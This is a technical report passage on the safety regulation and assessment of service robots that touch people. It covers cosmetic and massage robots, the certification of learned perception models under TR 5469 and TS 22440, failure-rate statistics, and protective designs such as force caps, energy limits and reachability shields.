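ARTAS, a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants, also serves a mainly cosmetic purpose, but the FDA cleared it as a medical device. It cuts into the scalp, whereas a lash robot only attaches extensions to eyelashes. According to Amundson, Hughes and Harding, ARTAS uses a version of an industrial arm rated for work near people, and its makers have to review and test all software that could endanger the patient. Amundson, Hughes and Harding designed their own robot to try to avoid those costs.

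Puncture Robotic (2026) says that its HAIRO robot, a newer competitor, uses machine learning to adjust its own settings as it extracts follicles. The company says the robot can extract up to 2,400 follicles an hour through needles no more than a millimetre wide, and that it damages fewer than 7.5% of them under specified conditions. That could still mean up to 180 damaged follicles an hour at full speed. HAIRO has a Class III certificate in China, the highest risk class there, and the company is seeking FDA clearance and European certification.

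The legal treatment of these robots depends more on what the tool does to the body than on how much damage an error could cause. Regulators have good reason to review hair-transplant robots, because cutting skin can cause infection and bleeding, even though a spoiled follicle means losing only a few hairs. The weakness in this approach is that lash robots get no comparable review, although they work millimetres from the eye and a misplaced tool could damage it.

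### What licences, liability law and UL 3300 add

Massage therapists in the United States generally need a licence. In *If You Are Uptight About AI, This May Relax You* (National Law Review, 2025), the law firm Sheppard Mullin asks whether a robot will need one too, and whether some jurisdictions will prohibit massage by unlicensed machines. A licence shows that a person has had training, but it would suit a robot poorly because a software update can change how every massage table in a chain behaves overnight. Licensing is more useful for the staff around the robot, who can screen clients and stop a session. This safeguard suits Luum, whose lash artists work with the machine, better than a robotic massage table with no staff in the room.

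Liability and consumer law mostly apply after something has gone wrong. The same article discusses whether an injured client would claim for malpractice, a defective product or both, and recommends that spas get an effective indemnity from the supplier. It says insurance for unproven AI may be hard to obtain, which could push makers towards independent testing. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has warned companies against overstating what their AI can do. An unqualified promise that robot massage is safe could draw the agency's scrutiny.

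Voluntary certification takes place before anyone is injured, but the available standard doesn't address the main question. UL 3300, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), covers commercial service robots that run without help from a trained person. A self-guided massage table could qualify, but a lash robot that needs an artist to intervene might not. The standard also excludes robots intended to treat people.

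UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* explains that arms designed to grasp or slide objects must not entrap a person. This rule suits parcel-carrying robots better than massage arms, which press a person against a table on purpose. Under UL's scope, parts that touch people may need additional requirements where biocompatibility matters, meaning whether a material irritates or harms the body. Those requirements would address the surface of a massage head but not the force it applies.

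The testing company UL Solutions issued its first UL 3300 certificate to Tally, a robot that scans supermarket shelves. IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot* lists tests for fire, electric shock and safe autonomous movement. OSHA has recognised UL to certify products to the standard since 31 December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* (2025). Employers may therefore start asking for the certificate. It would show that a massage table is unlikely to catch fire or give a shock, but not whether the table could bruise a customer's kidney.

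### The case for a dedicated standard

Supporters of a dedicated standard can point out that every maker now decides for itself what evidence of safety to offer. One company counts sessions, another relies on the certificate for an arm, and a third explains its magnets in a patent, so a spa owner can't compare them. A standard could require each maker to measure the greatest force after a sensor failure, test how the client is released in a power cut, and show what happens when the body model is several centimetres off. Small makers would benefit too, because insurers and spas would know what evidence to ask for.

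There are also good reasons to wait. The industry is small, and a magnetic lash tool has little in common with a massage arm, so one document might fit neither. The revised ISO 13482 already covers physical contact by commercial service robots and could include special requirements for massage. Most importantly, a committee would have little data for setting limits. The pain studies didn't test the muscles beside the spine or pressing that lasts for minutes, so any number chosen now would look more certain than it is.

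The lack of data is a reason to delay force limits, but not test methods. A technical specification could describe an instrumented model of a back that simulates breathing and coughing, a set of sensor faults to test and a way to report the results. Makers would then publish comparable force measurements, which researchers could use to plan the missing studies on people. Lash robots could have a separate, shorter document, which would need to include a maximum release force in every direction, a test in which the head moves suddenly and a test of where the glue ends up.

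## Assessing a learned perception model

The example robot has no magnetic joint to protect people when its vision is wrong, so its safety depends more on its learned body model. At the bench, the arm may move at 1.35 metres per second only where it can't trap a hand. On the massage table, the tool has to stay off the spine. If the robot uses the body model to meet either requirement, the certifier needs to know how often the model will be wrong, and functional safety has no agreed way to find out.

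### No written rule for a hand

To assess conventional safety software, an engineer traces each written requirement to the code that implements it and then to a test. For example, a light curtain might have to switch off its output within 11 milliseconds when something blocks a beam. The engineer can read the code that checks the beams, then block each beam and time the response.

Nobody can write such a requirement for recognising a hand, because a description like "five fingers joined to a palm" doesn't fit a fist, a mitten or a hand half hidden behind a bracket. Developers instead collect images, label the hands in them, and run a training program that adjusts millions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's output matches the labels.

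The main guidance on using learned perception models in safety systems is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and the formula that scores errors replace the specification. An assessor can check whether the network reproduces the labels, but not whether the labelled images fully define what counts as a hand.

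Tests of the code are also less useful. In ordinary software, different situations run different lines, so engineers measure how many lines their tests have reached. A typical network performs the same multiplications on every image, so testing it on one photograph of an empty bench would run nearly all of its code without showing how well it detects hands.

Developers can't fix a learned perception model's weaknesses one at a time. If they add 5,000 images of gloved hands to the training data, training changes the same parameters the model uses to detect bare hands, and bare-hand detection may get worse. In conventional software, developers usually design safeguards that don't interfere with each other and test each separately.

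The main difficulty in assessing a learned perception model is that nobody can reliably predict its output for a new image from its outputs for earlier ones. A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, because a hand turns a few degrees or the sun goes behind a cloud. Randomness is a lesser problem. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, write that identical inputs may give different outputs, particularly when a model's internal state varies. But developers can freeze the parameters after training, and on suitably configured hardware, a frozen network gives the same output every time it receives the same image.

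A perception model can fail even when no part is broken, and its failures come in clusters. If the training images contain no black gloves and the factory switches to them, the model may repeatedly miss workers' hands from the first day. Every robot with the same parameters would have the same problem, so running a second copy of the model as a check would add almost no protection.

### Three million hours without a failure

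A maker could try to avoid these problems by running the robots and counting failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the maker needs enough hours that a detector with a rate of λ would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / λ

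To show a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for PL d and SIL 2, a system would have to run for about three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 robots that each run 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years.

| Rate to support, per hour | Grade with that limit | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | PL b or SIL 1 | 300,000 | 1.5 years |
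| 10⁻⁶ | PL d or SIL 2 | 3 million | 15 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | PL e or SIL 3 | 30 million | 150 years |

One failure during the trial would raise the operating time required for PL d from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million, which would take nearly 24 years to accumulate. These hours are evidence only about the failure rate, and a grade has other requirements as well.

Even these figures are optimistic. Time at an empty bench provides no evidence about misses, because there is no hand to detect. If hands are within reach for half the working day and the maker counts only those hours, 15 years becomes 30. Somebody also has to notice each miss. When the model misses a hand and the arm passes beside it, nobody gets hurt and the robot's log may look normal. If the maker's checks catch only half of all misses, the time needed doubles again.

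Testing on recorded images avoids the wait for live events, but it still requires many samples. ISO/IEC recommends a large test database for human detection, with its size based on the target failure rate and the confidence required. Suppose a hand enters the example robot's space 60 times an hour and every miss counts as dangerous. Supporting the PL d rate would then take about 180 million independent recordings of a hand entering, with no misses.

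### Why high accuracy is not enough

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of images or people a model classifies correctly. TR 5469 treats accuracy as useful for managing training but generally not enough to show that a safety property holds. One reason is that accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed over time.

Suppose the example robot's camera takes 30 images a second and the model finds a hand in 99.9% of them. In an hour with a hand always in view, it misses the hand in 108 of 108,000 images. The controller ignores short gaps, so a hazard arises only when the model misses the hand in five images in a row. If the misses were independent, that would happen about once in nine billion hours. But if all 108 misses came together, the model would miss the hand for 3.6 seconds every hour. Even at the slow speed of 0.15 metres per second, the arm could descend 54 centimetres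 in that time.

Real errors are much closer to the second case, because consecutive video images are nearly identical. If the model misses a hand because of a shadow, it will probably miss it in the next image too. The same similarity makes test sets look larger than they are. Statisticians estimate the number of independent images that a set is worth with the formula

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

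where n is the total number of images, m is the number in each recording, and ρ measures how alike the results within a recording are, from 0 to 1. A hundred one-hour recordings contain 10.8 million images. If ρ is only 0.1, they are worth about 1,000 independent images. A maker that quotes the 10.8 million is overstating the evidence ten-thousandfold.

A perception model can have a good average result and still work badly for some groups of people. Suppose it misses 0.1% of bare hands and 20% of gloved hands, and 5% of the hands in the test images are gloved. It detects 98.9% of hands overall, but on a production line where everyone wears gloves, it would miss one hand in five. The miss rate could also be high for dark skin in poor light, loose sleeves or kneeling workers. A safety assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate in each condition and the longest run of consecutive misses.

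For the massage robot, an average error in distance can be equally misleading. If the robot's errors in locating the spine followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, an error of more than 5 centimetres would occur about once in 1.7 million estimates. But the model may also mistake a fold in the customer's garment for the edge of the back, and such errors don't follow the curve. The rabbit study by Yee and colleagues also showed that average error can fail to reflect danger.

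### When retraining voids the evidence

The failure-free hours are evidence only for the set of parameters that was tested. If the maker retrains the model, even to correct a known fault, the new version may fail on images that the old one handled correctly.

If the model is retrained every year, 100 robots would give each version at most 200,000 hours of use. No failures in that time would support a failure rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which isn't low enough even for SIL 1. The maker would need 1,500 robots to collect three million hours within a year.

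Replaying old recordings through the new version can recover some of the evidence. This works better for a fixed camera above a bench than for a learned planner, because changing the planner also changes where the robot goes and what it encounters. Each reuse weakens the test, because developers who keep correcting a model until it passes the same recordings gradually fit it to them. The maker therefore needs a reserve of recordings that the developers never see.

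The assessment evidence can become outdated even if the model itself doesn't change. ISO/IEC calls a change in the incoming data "data drift" and lists replaced sensors, seasonal changes and different lighting as causes. In "concept drift", the correct output for the same input changes. For example, if someone raises the robot's speed, a worker at a previously safe distance may be too close, even though the images look the same. Fitting a newer camera or speeding up the arm may therefore require reassessing the model.

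### The classes and usage levels in TR 5469

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 because established functional safety standards didn't cover AI, and some prohibited it. The report sorts AI technology into three classes by how well known methods can assess it:

- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology can't fully meet them, but additional methods can make up the difference.
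- Class III technology has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

Parts of the same product can fall into different classes. The libraries that carry out a network's multiplications are ordinary software, so an assessor can review them under IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, and place them in Class I. The trained network that runs on them is more likely to belong to Class II or III.

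A separate scale, the usage level, describes how the model affects safety. The right-hand column applies this scale to the example robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible use on the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety system and can make automated decisions | The body model decides when the arm must slow down |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system without making such decisions | A model checks the camera for dirt |
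| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A design tool helps engineers write an automatic stop |
| B2 | Helps develop a safety function that cannot | A design tool helps engineers write a warning for the operator |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner avoids people, so the safety stop has to act less often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because designers have separated the two | A model on an isolated computer counts finished parts |

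Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs appropriate additional requirements at levels A1 to C. For Class III, the report offers no solution at those levels. Level D is open to all three classes and is the only level that permits a model to keep learning during use. So if the massage robot's body model affects safety, it can't retrain itself on each customer.

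The scheme is helpful mainly because it requires the maker to state what the model does. The same body model is at level A1 if it decides when the arm may speed up, but may drop to level C if a conventional scanner decides that instead. The classes are less useful because a network belongs to Class II if suitable additional methods exist, and the maker and the assessor are likely to disagree about whether they do. TR 5469 can't settle that disagreement because it is a technical report.

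### The unfinished TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and for AI tools used in development. Makers will have to use it with existing functional safety standards.

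Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 will contain examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a certificate that cites TS 22440 now would refer to an unfinished text.

Until the specification is finished, makers have little guidance. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* finds that the existing machinery documents mostly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software. They contain little on which models to use, how to reduce errors or what to measure. *Dependable Person Detection*, from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute helping to write TS 22440, adds that only the car industry has begun to address the problem. ISO (2024) has published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, which BSI says draws on TR 5469.

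A robot maker can also consult IEC 62998-1, a general standard on sensors that protect people. Its scope includes sensors that distinguish a body or body part from other objects, as the body model does at the bench. It applies only where more specific sensor standards lack the necessary provisions. A draft of the next edition, which the Slovenian catalogue lists as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), includes collaborative robots among its applications.

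### Building a safety argument

No single test is sufficient, so the maker has to combine several kinds of evidence into a written argument, often called an assurance case. It starts with a claim that someone could prove wrong. For the bench, the claim might be that, under stated conditions and with a stated miss rate, the body model detects any hand within 60 centimetres of the tool in time for the arm to slow down.

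The stated conditions matter as much as the rate. They might include one seated worker, bare hands or blue gloves, lighting between 300 and 1,000 lux, and a camera at a fixed height. Narrower conditions make the claim easier to support, but the robot must then operate only within them. A light meter can detect a failed lamp and stop the arm. Detecting black gloves is harder, because it may require the same kind of model the maker is trying to assess.

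The maker next has to connect the test images to the risk assessment. TR 5469 lists four things to check, which for the bench become:

1. whether the data include every dangerous situation in the risk assessment, such as a hand under the descending tool
2. whether they cover the reasonable variations of each situation, such as different sleeves, skin tones and postures
3. whether there are enough images of each, from sufficiently varied sources
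4. whether the result stays the same when the image changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a slight shift in brightness

The number of trials needed grows quickly as test conditions are combined. If the maker chooses three degrees of occlusion (how much of the hand something hides), three ranges of skin tone, four types of glove or sleeve, four lighting conditions and four postures, there are 576 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 independent trials without a miss, so showing this for every combination would take about 172,800 trials.

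Software testers often reduce such numbers by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough here, which reduces the total to 4,800 trials. However, they may miss a failure that occurs only when a black glove, a deep shadow and a half-hidden hand are all present. The trials also need many different people, because 300 recordings of one worker's hand are far from independent.

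Simulation can supply rare cases that would be dangerous or slow to stage, such as a worker fainting across the bench. The maker then has to show that the simulated images are similar enough to real ones for the purpose. This requires comparing the model's results on matched real and simulated scenes, because an image that looks real to a person may lack the sensor noise that causes the network to make errors. Physical tests are still necessary to find hazards that nobody thought to simulate.

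Deliberate deception is another kind of rare case. Researchers have made networks produce wrong outputs by putting stickers on objects. ISO/IEC accepts that a maker may sometimes omit protection against such attacks if the only people who could carry them out are also the only people they could harm. That might apply to a worker alone at a bench, but not if a colleague could tamper with the camera's view.

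Many networks attach a score to each detection, which the controller can use as an estimate of uncertainty. The maker has to check that the scores match how often the model is right. If the model gives 1,000 detections a score of 90%, about 900 of them should be hands. Even accurate scores have a serious limitation, because a hand that the model misses completely gets no score. The system also needs to recognise when an image as a whole differs from the training data. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes a design that includes this kind of check alongside body-part, depth and motion detection.

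The maker has to keep checking its safety argument after the robot is in use. It can save the images whenever the body model's output conflicts with another sensor's, have people review them, and compare the miss rate with the rate it claimed. It should decide before the sale which result would make it slow down or withdraw the robots, because afterward it will have a strong financial reason to call the misses exceptional.

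### A test that followed the rules

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, two students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, worked with the Swedish research institute RISE to try to apply existing safety standards to a small learned system. Their camera system was meant to control access to a dangerous industrial area by recognising faces and sorting people into authorised, unauthorised and unknown. The students carried out a risk assessment under ISO 12100, based their safety requirements on ISO 13849-1, and took the data requirements and assurance argument from the car industry's ISO 8800.

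The students developed three versions of the system and trained the network on a small group of people in an unchanging setting. They compared full images, greyscale images, cropped images and cropped greyscale images. The best accuracy was 97%.

An accuracy of 97% is far too low for a gate that has to keep people away from a dangerous machine. If it applied to unauthorised people, about one attempt in 33 would succeed. It may not apply to them, because overall accuracy counts both admitting an unauthorised person, which Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson class as the critical failure, and turning away an authorised one, which is only a nuisance. A system could reach 97% with errors of either kind.

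The researchers did not test the system outside its controlled setting, and they say that this limits how far the results apply. The project still shows that a team can produce most of the paperwork for a safety function without learning how the model would behave in a new corridor.

Assessing how well a model locates tissue is harder still, because the tester may not know the right answer. A person can label a hand in a photograph but can't see a vertebra in a depth image of a clothed back. To measure the massage robot's errors, the maker would need medical scans, or a therapist to find the spine by touch and mark it. These reference positions also have errors. If the therapist's marks are off by up to a centimetre, the test can't show that the model is accurate to half a centimetre.

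### What the certificates cover

At least one learned person detector has a functional safety certificate, according to its maker. The Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its NeuraSafe camera sensor had achieved SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The company called it the first camera sensor of its kind in the world to gain such a certificate. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník identifies the certifier only as TÜV, a name that several German and Austrian testing groups share. The paper also reports that the sensor recognises people or body parts, and that it can slow a robot when someone enters a warning zone and stop it when they enter a critical zone.

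Neither account gives the wording of the certified function. A buyer would need to know the smallest body part the sensor must detect, the permitted distance and lighting, and how the certifier assessed the network itself. The certificate covers only NeuraSafe, not the company's cheaper NeuraSmart sensor, which Invanta promotes as a complementary safety system.

Field experience alone probably can't explain the grade. Technický týdeník reports sales of more than 70 NeuraSmart units since 2021. If 70 sensors had each run 2,000 hours a year for two years, the total would be 280,000 hours, slightly short of the 300,000 failure-free hours that SIL 1 would require. Those hours would also come from a different product. The certifier presumably relied mainly on the design and the development process, as certifiers do for conventional software.

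SIL 1 is too low for the example robot's protective stop and speed limit at the bench, which need SIL 2. It permits ten times as many dangerous failures as SIL 2. The certificate therefore falls well short of supporting Technický týdeník's conclusion that a workplace guarded by NeuraSafe is truly safe.

Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor, is worded far more precisely. It grades the device at SIL 2 and PL d for detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects in a protective zone, provided they are larger than the device's stated detection capability. An assessor can test that with objects of known size, because the sensor doesn't have to tell a hand from a box. Robotics 24/7's *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for human-robot collaboration* puts the sensor's rate of dangerous failures below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,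 or less than one failure in about 6.7 million hours.

The Sonair certificate rates protection against random hardware failures separately from protection against systematic faults. A camera with a learned perception model could do well on the first rating, since its chips and cables are ordinary. The model's blind spots are systematic faults, so a buyer can't judge them from a low hardware failure rate in a brochure.

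In some products, the word "safe" describes the parts around the model. LUIS Technology's *World innovation* advertises an AI camera for vehicles and mobile machinery with safe start-up, dirt detection, a safety processor and communication to ASIL-B, a car-industry safety grade. These features are useful, but the company states no safety grade for the network that detects people.

### Whether a learned model can earn a safety grade

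Supporters of grading learned models can argue that requiring a model to run for three million hours is a double standard, because nobody runs conventional safety software that long before certifying it. Assessors accept a disciplined development process as evidence for conventional software, and they could accept similar evidence about a model's training data, labels and tests.

Learned detection may also prevent accidents that conventional sensors cause indirectly. Technický týdeník reports that laser barriers stop production for a passing cart or a drop of water, and that technicians bypass the locks on safety fences. Workers would have less reason to bypass a detector that reacts only to people. Research groups are working towards such systems. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that uses cameras to detect people around robots. A project at the German university RPTU is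 developing human detection for humanoid robots, a controller that could be certified to SIL 3, and reusable safety arguments.

Learned models are only partly comparable to conventional software. A disciplined development process is convincing for such software because an assessor can also read the code and check it against a specification. For a learned model, the process is most of the evidence, and TS 22440 does not yet define what a good process is. Even a SIL 3 computer, such as the controller in the RPTU project, can run a network without error and still give the wrong answer.

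In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that after an accident today, people would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI. He thinks that one day he might instead have to explain why he hadn't used it. He notes that some people believe we have already passed that point for applications with simpler inputs.

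Kindermann's distinction between simple and complex inputs seems a better guide than a general rule for or against AI. Detecting a whole person with a fixed camera in a well-lit zone is a narrow task, and SIL 1 is plausible for it if the certifier has examined the data as closely as the electronics. Detecting a partly hidden hand at a busy bench is harder and needs SIL 2, but neither the failure-free hours nor an agreed method is available for that level. The body model should not perform that safety function yet. The case for the massage version is even weaker, because its maker has to show that the model can locate the spine, which cameras cannot see.

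## Designing so that a perception error does not injure

If a maker can't show that the body model is reliable enough to protect people, the robot needs protection that still works when the model is wrong. In the usual design, the learned model plans the motion, and a simpler, separately certified function caps the arm's force, speed and workspace. If the learned model commands a speed of 1 metre per second and the cap is 0.15, the arm moves at 0.15.

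The cap on force and speed needs its own sensors and a safety controller whose limits the planner cannot change. A certifier can then assess the cap with ordinary functional safety methods, because an engineer can write down, trace and test a requirement such as "never press with more than 90 newtons". The maker can retrain the learned model without recertifying the cap.

### What a cap catches and what it misses

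Suppose the massage robot aims for 60 newtons. Its cap permits 90 newtons, 0.1 metres per second, and movement inside a fixed box above the table that ends short of the headrest. The bench version has a similar cap. The body model then makes a mistake:

| Mistake | What the robot does | Does the cap help? |
|---|---|---|
| It places the back 4 cm too low | The tool keeps pushing after it touches the skin | Yes, the force reaches 90 newtons and the arm backs off |
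| Its estimate jumps 30 cm between two images | The planner requests a sudden fast movement | Yes, the speed stays at 0.1 metres per second |
| It mistakes the headrest for the shoulders | The tool heads for the customer's head | Yes, the arm stops at the edge of the box |
| It places the back 5 cm too far to the left | The tool presses on the spine with 60 newtons | No |
| It misses that the customer has turned over and slid down the table | The tool presses on the throat with 60 newtons | No |
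| It misses a worker's face at the bench | The tool approaches an eye at a permitted speed | No, there is no resistance to measure until contact |

Even where the cap helps, it has to act quickly. Using ISO's stiffness value for the back, a tool that keeps moving at 0.1 metres per second adds 35 newtons every 10 milliseconds. If the arm takes 30 milliseconds to stop, the force peaks at about 195 newtons, just under the 210-newton clamping limit.

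A force cap does not protect against errors that put a permitted force in the wrong place. Setting it for the most sensitive body part within reach would not solve this, because no force is acceptable on an eye or a larynx. A physical barrier is better where one fits. A rigid hood over the headrest, long enough to cover the neck, would block the tool even if the model's estimate of the head's position was wrong, though a customer who slid far enough out from under it would still be exposed. A hood cannot shield the spine and leave the muscle beside it within reach, so the designer has to use a broad, soft tool and less force there.

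### Lighter arms and breakaway tools

A light arm limits injury without any software. In the collision model, halving the example robot's effective mass from 12 to 6 kg would raise the permitted speed for a clamped hand from 0.15 to 0.21 metres per second. The main drawback is that a lighter arm usually can't lift as much. An arm with a spare joint can also reduce its effective mass by moving its elbow, as Zanella and colleagues note in their review of contact limits, but then the software has to predict the direction of the impact.

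A breakaway joint, such as the magnets on the lash robot, disconnects the tool when the load passes a set force. This limits how hard the arm can push through the joint, but the tool keeps its own momentum. If the example robot hits a trapped hand at 0.5 metres per second, the collision model predicts about 470 newtons for the arm and tool together. The 2 kg tool alone would still produce about 190 newtons, which is above the 140-newton clamping limit. A half-kilogram tool would produce about 97 newtons, plus the effect of any force the joint transmits before it opens.

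The arm also needs room to stop. With the reaction time and braking assumed for separation monitoring, it travels another 9 centimetres after the joint opens. Unless the tool can slide back or tip aside over that distance, the arm drives it into the hand again.

A low release force can also create a new hazard. Lifting the 2 kg tool with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared puts about 60 newtons on the joint, so a joint set to release at 60 newtons might drop the tool on anyone underneath during a fast lift.

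### Limiting energy

A controller can cap energy as well as force. At the 140-newton limit, a clamped hand stores about 0.13 joules, which is the kinetic energy of a 12 kg mass moving at 0.15 metres per second.

Considering energy also reveals a hazard that a speed limit misses. Many controllers pull the arm towards its target as if a spring connected the two. If a hand blocks the arm while the target moves another 20 centimetres away, a fairly soft spring of 1 newton per millimetre pulls with 200 newtons and stores 20 joules. The arm isn't moving, but it will lunge towards the target as soon as the hand slips out.

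Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, weaken this spring as the energy rises. Their controller scales the original stiffness by

r = 1 / (1 + (E / β)^α)

where E is the robot's energy, β is the energy at which the factor falls to one half, and α sets how sharply it falls. If α is 4, the spring keeps 94% of its stiffness at half of β and only 6% at twice β. The controller also adds damping when a person pushes the arm, so that the arm doesn't fly away. The researchers tested it on TALOS, a humanoid robot. Their stability proof assumes a fixed target position, and a robot that runs low on energy may never reach its target.

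An energy tank is a software record of how much energy the controller may still put into the robot's arm. The record starts at a fixed amount and falls as the controller adds energy. When it reaches zero, the controller can add no more. If nothing refills the tank, the controller cannot deliver more energy than the starting amount. This limit applies to any controller, including a learned one, but it depends on measuring the motors' work accurately.

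The tank's starting energy is hard to choose. Suppose a massage stroke drags the tool 40 centimetres against 10 newtons of friction. That takes 4 joules, while a clamped back at its force limit stores only about 0.63. A tank small enough to protect the back would run out partway through the stroke, but one holding 4 joules could release them all at once, and the collision model then predicts a peak force of about 530 newtons. The designer therefore also has to limit power, the rate at which energy can leave the tank.

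Zanella and colleagues warn that passivity does not prove a robot is safe. A passive robot cannot generate unlimited energy, which helps keep it stable when it touches something unknown. But a robot with a very large energy tank can also be passive, and the tank can hold enough energy to injure someone.

### Overriding unsafe commands

A control barrier function modifies a command before it reaches the motors. In a simple version, the permitted speed towards a forbidden region is proportional to the remaining distance:

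v ≤ γ × d

If γ is 2 per second, the tool may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres away and up to 0.02 from 1 centimetre. At each step, a small optimisation finds the permitted command closest to the planner's. A robot that starts outside the region never enters it if the model of the arm is accurate, a permitted command always exists and the region is in the right place. If the body model puts the throat 5 centimetres too far away, the tool can reach the real throat at up to 0.1 metres per second.

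The same method can limit energy. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) describes a limit that counts only the energy of motion towards an expected contact, so the arm can still move sideways or retreat quickly. The paper reports tests of a 0.05-joule limit on a Franka arm, whose speed peaked at 0.61 metres per second with no limit. Limiting the arm's total energy cut the peak to 0.14 metres per second, while limiting only the energy in the expected direction cut it to 0.56.

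This speed depends on an estimate of where the person is. In another trial, Zanella and colleagues limited energy only in a direction at right angles to the arm's main movement, and the peak speed was 0.57 metres per second, close to the speed with no limit. A person standing in the arm's path would have had almost no protection. The researchers set the direction by hand in every test and recommend limiting total energy when the direction is unknown. In a contact test with a limit of 0.25 joules, the directional limit reduced the peak force from 13.4 to 10.3 newtons, but the arm kept pressing with about 9 newtons either way. A limit on energy before contact therefore doesn't replace a limit on sustained force.

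Reachability analysis instead calculates everywhere the person and the robot could be in the next moments. The SARA shield, the method proposed in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, repeats the calculation in every control cycle:

1. It takes the next short movement the planner wants and adds a complete braking manoeuvre.
2. It calculates where each body part could be by then, at up to 1.6 metres per second.
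3. If contact is possible, it checks whether the robot could trap the person against a surface or between two parts of the arm.
4. It compares the robot's energy with the limit for that body part, type of contact and tool shape.
5. If the movement passes, the robot carries it out. If not, the robot performs the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The permitted contact energy depends heavily on the tool's shape. For a clamped hand, the shield permits 0.49 joules with a blunt tool but only 0.02 with an edge. With 12 kg of effective mass, those limits correspond to speeds of 0.29 and 0.06 metres per second.

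The researchers recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks, then simulated how much of its planned path a robot with a blunt tool would complete around them:

| Protection | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 metres of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
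| SARA shield, treating every contact as possible clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, separating clamping from free contact | 92.6% |

The fixed speed limit is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on locating the person. It achieves less than half the output of the full shield, and 0.25 metres per second is still too fast for the example robot when a hand could be trapped.

The shield's proof assumes a known upper limit on the error in the person's measured position, so it doesn't apply if the stated limit is 2 centimetres and the body model is off by 5. It also assumes that the person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact. The team used motion tracking to locate people, and in the clamping tests they entered the body part's position manually. All the measured forces stayed within the limits, but those tests didn't include a mislocated or undetected hand.

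### A second, independent sensor

Since the faster methods rely on perception, the maker can add a sensor that fails for different reasons than the existing one. Two depth cameras may both miss a hand in glare, while a laser scanner has different weaknesses.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) compared learned safety filters on a real humanoid. The robot collided in 80% of runs with a camera alone, 30% with lidar (laser distance measurement) alone and 20% with both. Most of this improvement came from lidar. Further training on data from the real robot reduced the rate with both sensors to 10%, which is still far too high for a safety function.

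A second sensor adds little to the safety case unless the maker can show that it is independent. Ding and colleagues gave their humanoid a lidar-based stop but left it out of their safety calculation because they hadn't established its reliability or independence. A second sensor can also interrupt the worker with more false alarms if either sensor can halt the arm.

The massage robot's second sensor would have to distinguish muscle from bone, which a laser scanner can't do. The robot could press lightly before each stroke and measure how far the tissue yields, because bone just under the skin yields less than muscle. A tense muscle may also yield very little, so the maker would have to test this check on many different backs.

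### Checks for unfamiliar situations

Another approach is to detect when the learned model is in a situation it cannot handle reliably. Most of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

These models often plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether the overlapping parts agree and uses a second AI model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that estimates how likely the task is to fail from the internal state of the model controlling the robot.

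The maker then has to decide what score triggers a stop. *FailureSpot* (2026), which aims to detect the moment a failure begins, uses conformal prediction to set this threshold. The maker records successful runs and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of similar runs, say 1%, would trigger a false alarm.

This guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a robot that makes 2,000 separately checked motions in a shift would stop needlessly about 20 times. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would cut that to about two, but setting the threshold would require at least 999 successful runs, and the check would miss more real failures.

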